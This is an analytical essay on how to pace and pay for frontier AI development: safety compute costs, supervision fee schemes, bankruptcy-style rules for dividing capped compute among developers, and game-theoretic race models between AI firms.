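The Institute for Progress would not start any of these restrictions yet. Its August 2026 report defines pacing as the conditional plan described earlier, in which incentives move resources out of risky automated research only after a company crosses a threshold. Under this plan, AI could still improve much faster than it does today, as long as jumps like the one in Claude Mythos's cyber abilities didn't happen every day.

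The institute sets five criteria for any policy adopted in the meantime.

1. It should target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. It should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up.
3. It should be cheap, or useful for other reasons, even if automated research turns out to pose little risk.
4. It should avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries.
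5. It should not create a regulator that is likely to misuse its power, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

The lag rule does fairly well on the second and third criteria, since companies can keep selling their newest models, and they lose little if AI contributes little to research. A risk ceiling does best on the fourth criterion because it rewards good safeguards, and worst on the fifth because it leaves so much to judgement. A checkpoint's effect on cautious companies depends on whether the leading company is one of them.

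The institute wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, to write guidelines in advance. The guidelines would cover the thresholds and how to reallocate researchers and compute, including how to keep AI companies commercially viable. Cost-sharing would have to be part of the guidance on commercial viability, but the institute doesn't say how the companies should split the loss.

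So far, developers that restrict a model for safety have generally borne the cost themselves. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, only to selected organisations that would use it for defence, and promised them up to $100 million in usage credits. In September, OpenAI released a version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers. Competitors did not compensate either company, though they also benefited from the time defenders gained to repair software.

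The restrictions probably cost less than the full sales value of the withheld functions. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that customer demand consistently exceeds its available compute. Chips that weren't running Mythos Preview for the public could therefore earn money running something else. OpenAI withheld only part of Astra and could still sell the rest. The larger danger for both companies was that a competitor would offer similar cyber functions to everyone and keep the customers.

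In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz discusses Amodei's list of Anthropic's costly choices, which includes delaying Mythos, filtering biology questions very strictly and refusing to sell to companies based in China. A regulator that wanted to credit such restraint would have to separate the choices Anthropic made freely from those Mowshowitz thinks circumstances forced on it.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale to mean that the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own, but that other pacing measures must apply to the whole industry. But The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the same prospectus disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. Anthropic will evidently bear some delay alone, but it hasn't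 promised investors how much.

### What safety work costs

Research compute is probably the largest cost of safety work. Anthropic reported that safety accounted for 6% of its research and development compute, based on a single sample week in July 2026. The safety share was 12% in the part of that work driven by AI systems, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The draft prospectus gave no total for safety spending and described the returns on it as unclear.

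Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, out of $8.95 billion for all purposes. If the July week was typical and the full $5.93 billion counts as research, 6% of it is about $356 million. That is about 4% of the company's total compute spending, slightly less than the 5% at which the AI Futures Project would start its compute floor for published safety research.

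Each company also has to decide which of its other activities gives up compute for safety work. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a single developer that uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. If the extra safety compute comes from the customers' share, they get less service now, but new models arrive on time. If it comes from capability research, customers keep their present service, but better models arrive later and the research chips take longer to become available for serving customers.

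Gan compares how much risk each option removes for the same loss of service to customers. The better option depends on the share of total compute that customers would receive once the frontier work was finished. In the baseline, taking compute from customers is better if that share is above 63.5%, and taking it from capability research is better otherwise.

The better source of safety compute also depends on how the developer already divides its compute. Gan finds that capability research becomes the better source once it uses more than about 64% of all compute, even if customers could use every chip it frees. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers, so on those figures its safety compute should come from research. Gan's result depends on the AI Futures Project's guesses about risk and on an assumed value for serving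 customers, and it uses a deadline in place of a competitor. A company with a real rival eight weeks behind may prefer to take the compute from customers, because that doesn't delay its releases.

Staffing adds to the cost of safety work. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees into safety and related work in recent months, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and is moving more than 100 others. Evaluators and auditors cost less than research compute but are still expensive. Anthropic's contract with Accenture alone averages $200 million a year, more than twice the $84 million annual budget that the Institute for Progress recommends for all of CAISI, with 184 staff.

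Incident response is harder to budget for. It may cost almost nothing in a year without a serious incident, but a breach like the one at Hugging Face can stop training, require outside investigations and leave other companies with systems to repair. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for the harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI regulation.

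### Ways of sharing the bill

Suppose that supervising L and S, the larger and smaller developers from the compute examples, costs $60 million a year. Supervising L costs $40 million and supervising S costs $20 million, since much of an audit costs the same whatever the developer's size. L has 1,000 units of compute and earns $9.5 billion a year. S has 200 units and earns $500 million.

| Who pays | L pays | S pays | Share of L's revenue | Share of S's revenue |
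|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each its own bill | $40m | $20m | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| Equal dues | $30m | $30m | 0.3% | 6.0% |
| Fees by compute | $50m | $10m | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Fees by revenue | $57m | $3m | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Public budget | $0 | $0 | 0% | 0% |

When each company pays for its own supervision, it has a reason to make its systems easy to inspect. But it usually also chooses the inspector, who then has an incentive to be lenient to keep the contract. Equal dues remove this dependence by paying inspectors through a common body, though they charge S ten million dollars more than its own supervision costs.

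Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded a common industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. Its AI Safety Fund, which pays for independent safety research, began with a little over $10 million from the four companies and several philanthropic donors. The announcement did not list individual contributions. Even if the companies had paid the full amount in equal shares, each would have contributed about $2.5 million. By the estimate above, Anthropic now spends that much on safety compute in little more than a day. Companies outside the forum can read the published results for free.

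Fees that grow with size are common where governments supervise companies closely. For example, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency charges national banks according to their assets. For AI developers, compute is probably a better measure of the danger they pose than revenue, but revenue is easier to verify because companies already have to report it to tax authorities and investors. Under a revenue-based fee, a company that trains frontier models but sells little would pay almost nothing.

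Paying for inspections from a public budget spares small companies the expense and lets the government choose the inspectors. The Institute for Progress would go further and let CAISI subsidise compute for companies' alignment teams. Taxpayers would then cover part of a cost that developers create, and a legislature could weaken supervision by cutting the budget. Amodei's principles would allow testing by a government agency or by government-approved outside organisations. That choice may determine who pays, since the public normally funds an agency and a company normally pays its auditor.

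Rare disasters need a different arrangement because no annual fee would cover them. For nuclear accidents, the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combines ordinary insurance with payments collected from the whole industry afterward. The operator of a large reactor site buys $500 million of cover from a pool of insurers. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, with at most about $25 million due in any year. With some 95 reactors, these contributions could total roughly $15 billion.

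Operators pay nothing into that second layer until an accident happens, and a company with ten reactors is liable for ten times as much as a company with one. Operators have a strong reason to watch one another, because a careless one can cost all the others money. An AI pool could copy this by basing each member's liability on its compute. If L and S had to raise $600 million after an incident, L would owe $500 million and S $100 million.

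The small number of frontier developers makes the idea harder to apply. Five companies sharing a $15 billion layer would owe an average of $3 billion each, but S earns only $500 million a year. If S defaulted, the others would have to cover its part or the victims would not be fully compensated. A safe developer would also owe money for a careless one's accident, so its managers would probably demand access to the other companies' safety records before joining.

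State laws have mostly left each company to pay for its own compliance, while placing lighter duties on small ones. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, assigns supervision to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Like California's SB 53, it imposes its heaviest duties only on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Both laws require companies to publish safety frameworks that also cover models used only internally, but the Institute for Progress notes that neither would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face breach.

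The exemption addresses the complaint that fixed costs burden small companies more, as in the first row of the table. According to Lawfare, Amodei has long argued that regulation should spare young companies that aren't working at the frontier.

But a revenue threshold also spares some companies that could train very capable models. Safe Superintelligence, which the Institute for Progress lists among the leading US developers, set out to do research before selling any product, so it could train such a model while earning far less than $500 million. The threshold also creates a sudden jump in costs. If each company pays its own bill, S owes nothing at $500 million of revenue and $20 million as soon as it earns slightly more. A fee that rose gradually with both revenue and compute would avoid the jump and reach companies that train large models but have few sales.

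## Mathematical rules for dividing a shortage

Dividing compute under a cap is what economists call a claims problem, in which several parties' claims add up to more than the amount available and a rule determines each party's share. The standard example is a bankrupt company that owes its creditors more than it has. Under a compute cap, the amount available is the compute that developers may still use, and each developer's claim is its baseline.

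Barry O'Neill gave the problem its mathematical form in *A problem of rights arbitration from the Talmud* (1982). A division has to meet three conditions: no party pays in, no party gets more than it claimed, and the awards add up to the amount available. Many rules meet all three. *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems* (Thomson, 2014) surveys the theory that followed, much of which consists of theorems about which rules have which desirable properties.

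### A puzzle from the Talmud

O'Neill's paper led two game theorists, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, to a passage in the Babylonian Talmud, an ancient text that underlies Jewish law. The passage describes a man who dies owing 100, 200 and 300 to three creditors, and gives the division of his estate for three possible sizes.

| Estate | Creditor owed 100 | Creditor owed 200 | Creditor owed 300 |
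|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 33⅓ |
| 200 | 50 | 75 | 75 |
| 300 | 50 | 100 | 150 |

The first row looks like equal division and the last like proportional division, but the middle row fits neither. One scholar suggested that a copyist had made mistakes.

Aumann and Maschler (1985), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud*, found the explanation in another passage, about two people holding a garment. One claims all of it and the other claims half. The second person concedes half to the first, so they split only the other half equally. The first gets three quarters of the garment and the second gets one quarter.

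Every pair of creditors in the table shares its joint award in this way. In the middle row, the first two creditors get 125 between them. The one owed 100 can't claim more than 100, so she concedes 25 to the other. They split the remaining 100 equally, which gives her 50 and the other creditor 75. Aumann and Maschler proved that for any debts and any estate, exactly one division passes this test for every pair.

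### Five rules applied to four developers

Suppose four developers, W, X, Y and Z, claim 50, 30, 15 and 5 units of compute, but a cap limits their combined total to 60. In the formulas below, *c* is a developer's claim, *T* is the total of all claims (100) and *E* is the total allowed (60).

The proportional rule gives each developer *c* × *E*/*T*, the same percentage of its claim. Here *E*/*T* is 0.6, so W gets 50 × 0.6 = 30, X gets 18, Y gets 9 and Z gets 3.

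The equal-awards rule gives every claimant the same amount, except that none gets more than it claimed. The formula is min(*c*, *a*), with *a* set so that the awards add up to *E*. An equal split would be 15 each, but Z claims only 5. That leaves 55 for the other three, or 18.3 each, which is more than Y's claim of 15. Y therefore gets 15, and W and X get 20 each from the remaining 40.

Under the equal-losses rule, every claimant loses the same amount, except that none can lose more than its claim. Each receives max(*c* − *b*, 0), where *c* is its claim and *b* is set so that the awards add up to the amount available. Splitting the 40-unit shortage equally would take 10 from each claimant, but Z claimed only 5. Z therefore loses 5, and the other three split the remaining 35, losing 11.7 each. W keeps 38.3, X 18.3, Y 3.3 and Z nothing.

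The Talmud rule, which Aumann and Maschler derived from the garment example, uses equal awards up to the halfway point and equal losses beyond it. If *E* is no more than half of *T*, the equal-awards rule applies to half-claims, so each developer gets min(*c*/2, *a*). If *E* is larger, each developer first gets half its claim, and the equal-losses rule divides what remains, with the other half as the claim. Here the half-claims are 25, 15, 7.5 and 2.5, which use 50 units and leave 10. The remaining half-claims also total 50, so the developers must lose 40 between them. Z can lose only 2.5 and Y only 7.5, so W and X lose 15 each. W therefore gets the last 10 units, and the awards are 35, 15, 7.5 and 2.5.

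A priority rule ranks the developers and gives each in turn its full claim or whatever remains, whichever is smaller. If larger claims come first, W gets 50, X gets the last 10, and Y and Z get nothing. If smaller claims come first, Z gets 5, Y gets 15, X gets 30, and W gets the remaining 10. The ranking could also follow seniority, as it does in Colorado River water law.

| Rule | W (claims 50) | X (claims 30) | Y (claims 15) | Z (claims 5) |
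|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 30 | 18 | 9 | 3 |
| Equal awards | 20 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Equal losses | 38.3 | 18.3 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Talmud | 35 | 15 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Priority by size | 50 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Developers that agree to "share the burden equally" can therefore still disagree about how much each should get. W would take the phrase to mean equal losses and expect 38.3 units, while Z would take it to mean equal awards and expect to lose nothing. The proportional and Talmud rules avoid this ambiguity because they give the same result whether the parties divide the 60 units they may use or the 40 they must give up. Theorists call such rules self-dual.

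Two of the rules appear in the AI proposals under other names. A flat ceiling on each developer is the equal-awards rule, and Larsen and Dean's 15% cap is the proportional rule with each developer's whole fleet as its claim. If L and S had based their claims to the 180 units on past research, the Talmud rule would have given L 100 and S 80, and the equal-losses rule would have given L all 180.

The rules also differ in whose allowances shrink when the cap tightens. If the cap falls from 60 units to 40, the proportional rule cuts everyone's allowance by a third. The Talmud rule takes all 20 units from W, whose allowance drops from 35 to 15. Z keeps 2.5 units under that rule at any cap between 10 and 90, so it would have little reason to care where in that range the regulator set the cap.

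### Properties that single out a rule

Equal treatment of equals means that parties with equal claims get equal awards. Four of the rules have this property, but the priority rule lacks it because it has to rank one of two identical claimants first. Equal treatment would stop a government from favouring one of two AI companies with the same baseline. It would also stop a regulator from rewarding the company with better safeguards, unless the safeguards were part of the claim.

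A rule is consistent if, when one party takes its award and leaves, applying the rule again to what is left gives the other parties the same awards as before. Suppose Y's government takes over its supervision and holds it to the 9 units it has under the proportional rule. W, X and Z then have 51 units for claims of 85, which is again 60%, so nobody needs to reopen the agreement. *Stable partitions for proportional generalized claims problems* (2023) lists all five rules as consistent, including the priority rule if one fixed ranking covers every group of parties.

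Some reasonable-looking compromises fail this test. O'Neill proposed averaging the priority rule over every possible order of the parties, which gives W 32.1 units, X 16.25, Y 8.75 and Z 2.9. If Y leaves with its 8.75 and the others apply the rule again to what remains, W rises to 33.3 and X falls to 15.2, so X would have reason to oppose Y's departure. Thomson reports that a weighted average of equal awards and equal losses is also inconsistent unless all the weight goes to one of the two.

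The economist Peyton Young proved that under any rule that satisfies equal treatment, consistency and continuity, a party's award depends only on its own claim and a single number common to everyone, like *a* in the equal-awards formula. Continuity means that a small change in the claims or the cap never causes a jump in the awards. The proportional, equal-awards, equal-losses and Talmud rules all have these three properties, so choosing among them requires another criterion.

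One candidate is protection of small claims. In its strong version, a developer gets its full claim if there would be enough for everyone once all larger claims were reduced to the size of its own. For Y, the reduced claims are 15, 15, 15 and 5, which add up to 50, so Y gets all 15 of its units. For X, they add up to 80, which is more than is available, so X has no such guarantee.

According to Thomson, equal awards is the only rule that has both this protection and a property called composition down. Under composition down, when the amount available falls, the result is the same whether the parties start again from their original claims or treat their current awards as the claims. Developers would therefore not have to choose a baseline for a second cut. Proportional division also has this property, but the Talmud rule does not. If the cap fell from 60 to 40, the Talmud rule would give W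 15 units measured from the original baselines and 27.5 measured from current allowances. An agreement based on that rule would have to specify which baseline applies.

With four parties, a weaker protection guarantees each at least a quarter of its claim, or a quarter of the total available if its claim is larger than that total. The equal-losses rule fails this test because it gives Y 3.3 units, below its minimum of 3.75. The proportional rule passes here but would fail under a severe cap. With 10 units allowed, it would give Z 0.5, below its minimum of 1.25. Only the Talmud rule combines this minimum with consistency and self-duality.

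*Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (2026) analyses compromise rules that first give each claimant a fixed minimum, or its full claim if that is smaller, and then divide the rest in proportion to what each is still owed. With a minimum of 5 units, the four developers first receive 20 in total. The remaining 40 cover half of their unmet claims of 45, 25, 10 and 0, so the final awards are 27.5, 17.5, 10 and 5. W receives 2.5 units less than under the proportional rule, but Z can continue its whole research programme. A minimum of zero gives the proportional rule, and a high enough minimum gives equal awards.

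None of these theorems settles which property matters most. How people choose between the rules is a question for laboratory experiments.

### Mergers, spin-offs and transferred baselines

Companies can change their claims by reorganising. The table shows how many units those making each change would gain or lose in the four-developer example. The last column covers a developer that simply reports a larger baseline.

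| Rule | W splits into two firms claiming 25 each | X and Y merge | X claims 40 instead of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0 | 0 | +3.8 |
| Equal awards | +7.5 | −7.5 | 0 |
| Equal losses | −5.8 | +5.8 | +6.7 |
| Talmud | −5 | +3.8 | +5 |
| Priority by size | −20 | 0 | 0 |

The equal awards rule rewards spin-offs, as the flat ceiling did when L split in two. The equal losses rule rewards mergers, because two small companies that would each have lost most of their claims share a single loss after merging. The Talmud rule can reward either, depending on the cap. When the cap allows more than half of all claims, as here, companies can gain by merging but not by splitting. With a cap of 40 units, the reverse is true, and W would raise its total from 15 to 20 by splitting.

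Only the proportional rule prevents claimants from gaining by either merging or splitting their claims. O'Neill proved a version of this result, and de Frutos (1999), in *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem*, distinguished the rules that prevent gains from merging from those that prevent gains from splitting. Calleja and Llerena Garrés (2022), in *Non-manipulability by clones in bankruptcy problems*, found that the proportional rule is still the only one that qualifies when the requirement covers only identical claimants, provided all claims are positive rational numbers, which counts of chip-hours are.

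Developers can also transfer claims to each other without merging. Under equal awards, suppose W shifts 10 units of its baseline to Z, perhaps by running training jobs on Z's account before the measuring period. The claims become 40, 30, 15 and 15, and everyone gets 15 units. W and Z together get 30 instead of 25. W can pay Z for the use of its allowance, so both gain at the expense of X, which loses 5.

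*Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations* (Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai, 2005) gives exact conditions under which only the proportional rule makes such transfers unprofitable.

1. There are at least three parties.
2. The rule hands out the whole amount available.
3. No party's award is negative.
4. A party with a claim of zero gets nothing.
5. No two parties can change their joint award by moving claims between themselves.

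The fourth condition excludes a rule that ignores claims and gives all four developers 15 units. Nobody could manipulate that rule by transferring claims, but it would give Z three times what it asked for and 15 units to a company that had never trained a model. The first condition matters because two developers on their own always get the whole amount between them, so transferring claims can't change their total. If a cap covered only L and S, this argument would not support choosing the proportional rule over others.

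Priority by size has a weakness that the table doesn't show. X gains nothing by raising its claim to 40, but if it claims 51, it overtakes W and its award rises from 10 to 51. W would then get 9, giving it a strong incentive to claim 52.

### Inflated claims

A rule that stops parties from gaining by merging, splitting or transferring claims does not protect against inflated claims, because those changes leave the total claimed the same and inflation raises it. Under any sensible rule, claiming more never reduces a party's award, so a party loses nothing by exaggerating unless somebody checks.

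*Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) describes an earlier result by Itai Ashlagi and colleagues for parties who can claim any amount up to a common limit. If the rule gives equal claims equal awards and never gives a larger claimant a smaller award, everyone ends up with an equal share, or with the limit if that is lower. In the example, all four developers would claim the maximum and get 15 units each. Without verified baselines, proportional, Talmud and equal-losses agreements would therefore all set the same cap for every developer. Z would gain the most and W would lose the most, so the largest developers have a strong interest in audits.

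Zumer and colleagues then ask how much a false claim must cost to deter lying. In their model, a party bears a cost for each true unit it proves and at least as high a cost for each false unit, including the expected penalty. A party does best by being honest if proving a true unit costs less than the award it brings and claiming a false unit costs more. Under the proportional rule, an extra claimed unit brings W 0.30 units and Z 0.57, so for both to be honest, proof would have to cost less than 0.30 per unit and lying more than 0.57.

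But a regulator usually has to set these costs before it knows the claims, and over all possible claims the gain from claiming an extra unit ranges from almost nothing to almost a full unit. The proportional rule can therefore guarantee honesty in every case only if proof is free and each false unit costs a whole unit. Audits are never free, so the rule cannot provide that guarantee. A variant of the Talmud rule that switches at one over the number of parties, instead of at one half, tolerates the widest range of costs. With four developers, it works if proof costs at most a quarter of a unit and lying costs at least three quarters. It would give W 37.5, X 17.5, Y 3.75 and Z 1.25, close to the equal-losses result.

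This guarantee matters less if a regulator can adjust its penalties after seeing the claims. It also covers only false claims. If a developer actually runs more experiments before the measuring period, as L did earlier, any honest auditor would confirm its larger baseline. Using a measuring period that ended before anyone expected a cap would prevent this.

### Legitimacy and staying in

Theorists normally take the claims as given, verified and legitimate. This is reasonable for a creditor, since a contract says what the company owes. Aumann and Maschler note that some authorities rejected the garment as a guide to bankruptcy because the two people holding it can't both be right, whereas all the creditors' claims are valid. A developer's baseline fits neither case very well. It records how much compute the company used, but nobody promised the company it could keep using that much. If W reached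 50 units by ignoring risks that Y took seriously, the proportional rule would still give W more than three times Y's allowance.

Ranking types of claim instead of companies would partly address this. Ju and colleagues show how to extend the proportional rule to creditors who hold both bonds and shares, when bonds are paid first. The rule pays each class in full until the money runs out, then divides what is left proportionally within the next class. Suppose a cap covers both safety and capability research, safety research comes first, and it makes up 5 of W's units, 10 of X's, 4 of Y's and 1 of Z's. Those 20 units are granted in full. The remaining 40 cover half of the other 80 claimed, so W gets 27.5 in total, X 20, Y 9.5 and Z 3. X gets two units more than under the plain proportional rule because a third of its work is safety research. However, the relabelling problem would return.

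The basic model also assumes that a party cares only about its own award, but developers care about each other's too. Equal awards would leave W with as much compute as X, although W started with two thirds more. W might prefer a smaller award that preserved its lead.

The theory also doesn't establish that a party will stay in the agreement. Aumann and Maschler analyse groups of claimants acting together and show that the Talmud division is the nucleolus of the resulting game. This is the division that keeps the largest grievance of any group as small as possible. But they define what a group can secure on its own as whatever would remain after everyone else had been paid in full. For W that is 10 units, since X, Y and Z together claim 50 of the 60. This limit holds for a creditor, who can't take more than that from the estate by walking out of court. But W already has its chips, so it could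 leave a voluntary agreement and go back to using all 50 units.

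## Models of rival developers under a shared restriction

Whether W would gain by leaving depends on how X, Y and Z would respond. Economists study such choices with race models, in which each developer decides how fast to go while expecting its rivals to make the same calculation.

### Trading safety for speed

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, several teams race to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and then picks a safety level *s* from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus *s* wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

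A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams can see one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing less than *s* − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth just under *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up has no reason to overtake as long as *e* × *s* is at most Δ, so the leader can choose a safety level as high as Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses 0.2 and accepts an 80% risk of disaster.

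In this model, a lead therefore benefits everyone, because the leader uses it to improve safety. A flat ceiling that brought L and S level would leave neither with a lead to use, while a proportional cut would preserve L's lead. This supports protecting leads only if the race continues under the restriction and the leader does use its lead for safety.

More rivals make the race more dangerous. Suppose capabilities range from 0 to 1 and enmity is full, meaning that each team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster. If no team knows any capability, even its own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of 1/*n*, so the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If every team can see all the capabilities, teams cut safety to win close races. The gap between the top two teams averages 1/(*n* + 1), and the average risk rises to 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

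This result raises a concern about proposals that begin with audited compute disclosures, because the disclosures would show rivals how close they are to each other. But the teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model choose only once, so they can't react to anything they learn afterward. Developers that interact repeatedly can use the same information to catch each other cheating.

Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager added a price for compute in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023). Their developers divide spending between safety and performance, and the researchers calculate the equilibria numerically. Among identical developers, more expensive compute makes AI safer only if extra resources raise performance faster than safety. Otherwise, a compute tax could make AI less safe by reducing safety more than performance.

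They also looked at subsidies. When one developer is more productive, subsidizing it often improves overall safety more than giving the same subsidy to its rival. Subsidizing a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its competitors also usually improves safety, but subsidizing one that is only somewhat more careful often lowers it. An unconditional subsidy to a developer that is behind could therefore make the race closer without making it safer.

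### When a developer keeps its word

A payment can work differently if the laggard receives it only while it complies. Suppose developers renew an agreement every period. Each gets *c* per period from keeping it, *d* in the one period when it cheats, and *p* per period in the race that follows. Let *w* be the weight a developer puts on the next period compared with this one. This weight is lower if the developer is impatient, and lower still if the company might fail or the technology might make the agreement irrelevant.

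Keeping the agreement forever is worth *c* + *wc* + *w*²*c* and so on, which adds up to *c*/(1 − *w*). Cheating is worth *d* now and *wp*/(1 − *w*) afterwards. Multiplying both by 1 − *w* shows that the developer keeps its word if *c* ≥ (1 − *w*)*d* + *wp*, which rearranges to

*w* ≥ (*d* − *c*) / (*d* − *p*).

Suppose *d* = 10 and *p* = 3 for both developers, and the cut leaves the leader with 6 and the laggard with 4. The leader then needs a weight of 4/7 (0.57), and the laggard needs 6/7 (0.86). If both have a weight of 0.75, the laggard cheats and the agreement fails, even though both would prefer the agreement to the race.

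If the leader pays the laggard 1 in every period, each gets 5 and needs a weight of 5/7, or 0.71. Both now comply.

| Developer | Payoff from keeping the agreement | Weight needed if cheating pays for one period | Weight needed if it pays for two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, no payment | 6 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Laggard, no payment | 4 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Either, after a payment of 1 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

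At a weight of 0.75, each developer must get at least 4.75 to stay in the agreement, so the leader can pay the other anything from 0.75 to 1.25. At 0.70, each would need 5.1, which is more than half of the 10 they have between them. No side payment could then keep both in, because side payments redistribute the total without increasing it.

The timing of the payment also matters. If the leader pays at the start of the period, the laggard can take the money and cheat, which raises its temptation to 11. The laggard then needs a weight of exactly 0.75, so the agreement barely holds. The leader can avoid this by paying after an auditor has checked the period. The payment need not be cash. Under tradable permits, for example, a regulator could give the laggard extra permits that the leader would have to buy.

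The last column shows why inspection matters more than either party's goodwill. When cheating goes unnoticed for two periods, the condition applies to *w*² instead of *w*, and at a weight of 0.75 even the leader would cheat, with or without a payment. More frequent checks help because a developer that gives next year a weight of 0.75 gives the next quarter about 0.93. Quarterly reports could therefore sustain an agreement that would fail with yearly reports.

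In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) derive a related condition for two AI firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's.

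The outcome depends on the disaster rate that racing would bring, which Fudenberg and Koh express as a single number, the effective hazard.

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), two firms level with each other and with safety can't sustain pacing, because racing pays them better.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both stable.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable and all-out racing is not.

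In one of their illustrations, *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = ½, so the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which falls between them. Per unit of starting profit, two firms that are level earn 0.40 by pacing forever and about 0.345 by racing forever. A firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.340, slightly less than if it had raced too.

This is a milder problem than the prisoner's dilemma that Axios described, because pressing on is a firm's best choice only if its rival does too. The firms lack a reason to expect restraint from each other, and a credible joint announcement might provide one.

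If the hazard never exceeds the upper boundary, the threat to race forever after any breach sustains pacing whenever each firm does at least as well by pacing as by racing. The firms see each other's capabilities immediately, so a firm that cheats gains nothing before its rival reacts. The repeated-agreement condition therefore loses its *d* term and reduces to *c* ≥ *p*.

Real developers keep models in-house for months before release, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag during which neither firm can see the other's newest model. When the hazard is in the middle range, pacing is sustainable only if the lag is below a certain limit, because a longer lag lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead. If the hazard is high enough, pacing is sustainable whatever the lag. Evaluators with access to internal models would in effect shorten the lag. This is a stronger argument for Amodei's first step than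 the argument that evaluators would catch unsafe behaviour.

The model also implies an uneven division of the burden. The firm that is behind runs at full speed until it catches up, while the firm in front slows or stops, giving up its lead. The leader accepts this only if safety is close enough, and otherwise keeps racing. The firms can choose only their speed, so the laggard can't offer to buy time and the leader can't offer money to keep part of its lead.

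The value of waiting depends heavily on the assumption that safety advances at the same rate whatever the firms do. Waiting would be worth less if safety advances came mainly from work on the newest models, since a pause would slow them, and worth more if compute freed by the pause went into safety research.

### One rule for several racing developers

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies the gap between racing and a common limit in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The model has three identical developers. Each chooses a fixed share of its compute for capability research, devotes 5% of its compute to safety, and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys the business of all three.

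Gan takes an 18-month race at full speed and a 75% chance of catastrophe from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and adds a commercial prize equal to half the industry's final value. In the model, arriving a year before a rival multiplies a developer's odds of beating it by 2.5.

Each developer decides whether another month of delay would reduce the danger enough to justify waiting. Under a common rule, developers would wait if the month lowered the accumulated hazard by 0.25 percentage points, which matches the monthly cost of delaying profits. A racing developer would wait only for a reduction of 8.3 points. It counts only a third of the hazard it creates, which triples the threshold to 0.75 points, and the chance of losing the prize adds another 7.5.

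| Case | Compute share for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

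Developers would not keep to the common share voluntarily, since each could gain by speeding up again. If only one slows down, its rivals slow down only partly, and Gan finds that this achieves much less than a rule that applies to all of them. If every developer must use 25% of its compute for safety but faces no limit on speed, they put all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6%. The White House accord of September 2026 has the same weakness in this model, because it provides for audits but does not limit speed.

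Full and immediate publication of capability findings would, in theory, slow developers as much as a common rule would, because none could get ahead by hurrying. But any delay in publishing would restore some of the incentive to race, and foreign rivals could read the findings too. The AI Futures Project's minimum for published safety research is a much weaker version, since companies could keep the rest of their capability work private.

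The racing speed of 50% is an input, since Gan chose the value of a head start that would make three racing developers use 50% of their compute for research. With half that value, they would use 8%, and with twice that value, 95%. If the whole period lasted less than about 13 months, no value would produce 50%. A more basic assumption is that safety research produces knowledge. If it didn't, waiting would only lengthen the time spent with dangerous models, and developers would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

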